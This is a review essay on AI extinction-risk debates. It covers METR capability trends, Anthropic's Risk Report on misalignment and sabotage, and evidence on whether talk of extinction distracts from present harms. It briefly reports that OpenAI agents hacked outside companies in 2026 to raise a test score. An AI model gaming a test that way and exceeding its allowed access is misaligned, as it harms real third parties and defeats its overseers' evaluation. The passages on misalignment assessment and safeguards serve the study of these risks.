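Evidence from the past year counts against the sceptics' view of the technology. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

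The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

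Snoswell's claim that the models' foundation is "incompatible with reasoned thought" is even harder to square with mathematics, where models have since produced new and correct reasoning on problems that defeated experts for decades. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, have versions that a computer can check line by line.

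Coghlan's doubts have held up better where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Bennett's remark that the technology was not even close to superintelligence now looks wrong for mathematics but still defensible for judgement.

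One step in the 2023 scenarios, AI speeding up AI research, has also become more concrete. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed and making decades of progress in months. Nothing that dramatic has happened. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

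### Why capability is not a pathway

A model that can prove theorems could cause a "rogue AI" catastrophe only if it also had goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and acted on them without anyone stopping it in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised around these steps. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that misalignment might cause. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report treats chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat. The report therefore still covers the one category that Cristianini was prepared to take seriously.

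In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) looked for a route to catastrophe in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. By then the models were far more capable than any Bennett had dismissed in 2023.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, each doubling of the time horizon removes some of the protection. The review was also fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's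 internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked outside companies to get a higher score on a test. This was a small example of proxy gaming, the category missing from Cristianini's examples, and it happened outside the laboratory with real victims. Such hacking is still very far from extinction, and nobody has yet described all the steps in between.

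Anthropic's own assessment has become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, the company called the risk "low".

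## June 2023 onward: does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In the weeks after the extinction statement, several academics argued that talking about extinction does harm now by distracting from present problems. Attention is limited, and a minister who spends time on extinction has less time for biased software or exploited workers. A person can accept this distraction argument and still believe that AI might one day kill everyone. Unlike the objections about pathways and motives, it is a claim about cause and effect in the present, so researchers can test it.

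### The ELLIS board's ten harms

Seven board members of ELLIS, a European network for machine-learning research, including Oliver and Schölkopf, argued in The Conversation on 21 June 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Gizmodo reprinted their article as *AI Fatalism Won’t Help Us Deal With Its Actual Risks*. They regarded all existing AI as "narrow", or limited to specific tasks, and wanted to prioritise ten problems it was already causing. These were manipulation of behaviour and opinion, discrimination, lack of transparency, privacy violations, exploitation of low-paid workers who label data, carbon emissions, invented content, fragile models, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

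They then compared the "remote possibility" of an uncontrolled superintelligence with dangers people face today. They counted 3.6 billion people highly vulnerable to climate change, roughly 1 billion living on less than a dollar a day, and 2 billion affected by conflict. But this comparison also counts against prioritizing AI's present harms. Neither chatbots nor superintelligence caused those dangers, and a government that ranked problems this way would deal with hunger long before biased hiring software.

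The comparison also leaves out how bad the remote possibility would be. Under the rule of risk management that the philosopher Huw Price gives in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. The ELLIS board members gave no probability, so we can't tell whether their "remote" is anywhere near that low. But Price's rule only helps us decide when a risk deserves attention, not how much money to take from other problems.

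Oliver and colleagues argued that talk of existential risk draws attention away from documented harms, leaves out the range of views among researchers, and adds to unnecessary panic. They complained that the recent open letters had focused mainly on existential risk. That is true of the extinction statement but less true of the pause letter, which also included questions about propaganda and lost jobs.

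They were right that a list of signatures shows only the researchers who agree. The same limit applies to the board. In its own statement nine days earlier, *Our view on the global conversation about the societal risks of AI* (2023), the board noted that it did not claim to speak for all of ELLIS. It also wrote that a focus on superhuman AI "may divert attention" from present harms. By 21 June the seven had dropped the "may", but they gave no measurements to support the firmer claim.

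### Eisikovits and the loss of judgement

Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, answered the extinction statement on 5 July 2023. Scientific American reprinted the article as *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*. Eisikovits agreed with the ELLIS board that fears of catastrophe were overblown, but was not much more alarmed by the harms the board listed. Deepfakes, voice-cloning scams and biased loan decisions were "big problems" that needed policymakers' attention, but they had been around for a while and were "hardly cataclysmic".

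Eisikovits worried about how handing tasks to machines affects people. People who let algorithms decide whom to hire or who should get a loan will get worse at judging for themselves. When recommendation engines predict what people will like, people lose the pleasure of finding something they love by chance. If ChatGPT ends writing assignments, universities lose one of their main tools for teaching critical thinking. Eisikovits calls this danger existential in the philosophical sense, because it threatens abilities that people consider essential to being human. The species would survive, but "our way of existing will be impoverished".

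Most of the harms on the ELLIS list have a victim and somebody to blame. A rejected applicant can sue an employer, and a regulator can fine a company that misuses data. But if a manager lets software shortlist candidates for ten years and then finds she can no longer judge a CV, nobody has wronged her, because she chose the convenience each time. It is hard to write a law against that, which may be one reason the problem gets little attention whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

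Eisikovits offers a plausible mechanism, since unused skills fade, but gives no measurements of the decline. Part of the case against catastrophe is also weaker now. Eisikovits dismissed as science fiction a scenario in which an AI shuts down phone networks and traffic lights to get its owner a restaurant table. OpenAI's hacking agents did something similar in 2026, on a much smaller scale.

Losing the ability to judge is also more closely connected to existential risk than Eisikovits suggests. Businesses would slide more easily into the autonomous economy that Hendrycks and colleagues describe if their managers had forgotten how to decide for themselves.

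### Two claims in one argument

Critics outside The Conversation made similar arguments. In mid-May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems. In June a Nature editorial, the main target of Price's essay, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Simon Coghlan repeated the worry in The Conversation's October 2025 panel.

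The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms usually combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. The other is that governments, funders and universities devote less money, legislation or expertise to present harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, voters might keep worrying about their jobs while a ministry hires specialists in bioweapons.

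Seven philosophers and social scientists laid out the institutional version step by step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group has a connection to one side of the dispute. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

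- more hype about AI and more investment in it
- technology executives who dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation
- companies that steer public debate towards future risks
- politicians who aim their legislation at future systems

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT can explain both that growth and the alarm about existential risk. Executives have a lot of influence, but they had it already. Companies still worry about present harms that embarrass them. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased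 and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California has since passed a law on frontier AI, but it did not have to give up its deepfake laws to do so.

Swoboda and colleagues also point out that executives in industries such as tobacco usually play down the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Cigarette companies met in 1953 and decided to fend off regulation by calling for more research, whereas Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. The disagreement is about whether a company gains by announcing that its product might kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues think the strategy would be risky, because frightened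 politicians tend to regulate more. Events since 2023 partly support them, since the European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models and the American state laws on frontier AI fall on the companies whose heads signed the extinction statement.

They reply to the second premise that attention is not always zero-sum, because interest in one danger of a technology can raise interest in others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from a data set may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the evidence its proponents had offered, though the evidence on the other side also consists mostly of a handful of examples.

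### The reply from two of the statement's drafters

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, researchers who had volunteered to help draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, answered the critics in TIME in August 2023. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued that present harms and extinction risk share root causes.

One root cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. An American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm estimated need from past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. The other root cause is competition with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority adopted AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly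 accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on them.

Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies for both kinds of danger: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and research on social impacts. Audits are the most convincing of these. Auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and could use similar access to test whether a system evades human control. Oversight of computing power is less widely useful. A government that watched only the largest training runs would have missed the Dutch system, which needed far less computing power than GPT-4.

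The health algorithm closely resembles the proxy gaming on the Center for AI Safety's list, and in this case the two harms do share a cause. It is less clear how reliable AI would help the workers who label data or reduce the carbon footprint of data centres. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Their reply shows that the two kinds of work can support each other, but it doesn't show that funders never have to choose between them.

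### Three experiments on public worry

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

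Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in writing style.

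Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines, with p-values in brackets, adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
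|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

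The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. The only sign of distraction is in Study 2, where the rating for the impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. In Study 3 the rating rose slightly, and the figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Study 3 also deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, rather than one of each kind as in Study 2. But it had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain.

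Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Worry about existential risk rose by only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale and still ranked below worry about bias and misinformation, which counts against the ELLIS board's charge of panic.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the result "rather definitive" and says it shows that existential headlines clearly increase concern about immediate risks. This goes too far, because most of those increases were not statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi claim only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

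Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following months of news coverage. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had probably already heard about AI and extinction. Newspapers have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about bias, and a comparison with people who read nothing cannot measure what readers lose as a result.

The experiments are good evidence that a brief reminder of extinction does not make people indifferent to present harms. But they tested individuals, so they provide very little evidence about how talk of extinction affects budgets or laws.

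Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, has given up both versions of the argument. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had questioned the extinction statement on the day it appeared. When the Zurich results came out, Narayanan wrote "I was wrong about the distraction argument" in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

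### Money, law and official attention

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 fits Narayanan's account, because it dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as requiring safety tests. The British summit that autumn fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting will naturally concentrate on global dangers. That is reasonable, but the ministers still had limited time to discuss other harms.

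Swoboda and colleagues report that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after the spring of 2023. But ChatGPT was raising interest in everything to do with AI, and searches about bias might have grown faster without the extinction statement.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

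The claim that institutions neglect present harms has persisted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) asserts, without measurements, that talk of existential risk diverts funding and policy attention. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on algorithmic bias with research on speculative ethics, such as robot rights. It reports similar numbers of publications but substantial differences in funding and influence on policy, and states that these findings do not show one field displacing the other. Robot rights are also a different subject from extinction.

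The most detailed institutional evidence is a count of the topics American officials and legislators write about. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Its categories match the ELLIS list fairly well, although lost jobs and exploited workers share one.

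| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| **On the ELLIS list** | | |
| Unreliable or fragile systems | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | 130 | 50 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
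| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| **Closer to existential risk** | | |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

The ELLIS board has a point about the environment, jobs and the concentration of power, which federal documents seldom mention and almost never address in detail. But the documents mention environmental harm at least as often as AI pursuing its own goals, the danger that critics most often call science fiction. Dangerous capabilities and weapons both come up more often than discrimination, which gives critics some support, but those categories include ordinary crime and national security, so we can't attribute all of that attention to fear of extinction.

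Hung and colleagues suggest that social and economic risks get little coverage because they raise questions about values and fair shares that people find hard to agree on. They also left out general laws, such as those against discrimination, and relied on an AI model to classify the documents. More importantly for the distraction argument, they pooled six years of documents, so their totals cannot show whether attention to any harm fell after spring 2023.

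State governments pay even less attention to rogue AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports from AI committees in 18 states. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports and worse jobs or inequality in 44%, but none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. Only 5% raised the loss of human agency, the category closest to Eisikovits's concern. Rogue AI cannot have crowded out that concern, since none of the reports mentioned rogue AI. *Brainrot* (2026), which also argues that loss of skills is a neglected risk, attributes the neglect to companies prioritizing risks the law already covers, following their commercial interests, and finding harm to people's thinking hard to identify.

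Studies from other countries also offer little support for the distraction argument. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) describes long-term structural risks as less visible than near-term harms in African policy debates, although it counts the concentration of power, which the ELLIS list treats as a present harm, among the long-term risks. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, where lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what politicians said about threats. When they discussed regulation, their main topic was copyright and protection for the media and creative industries.
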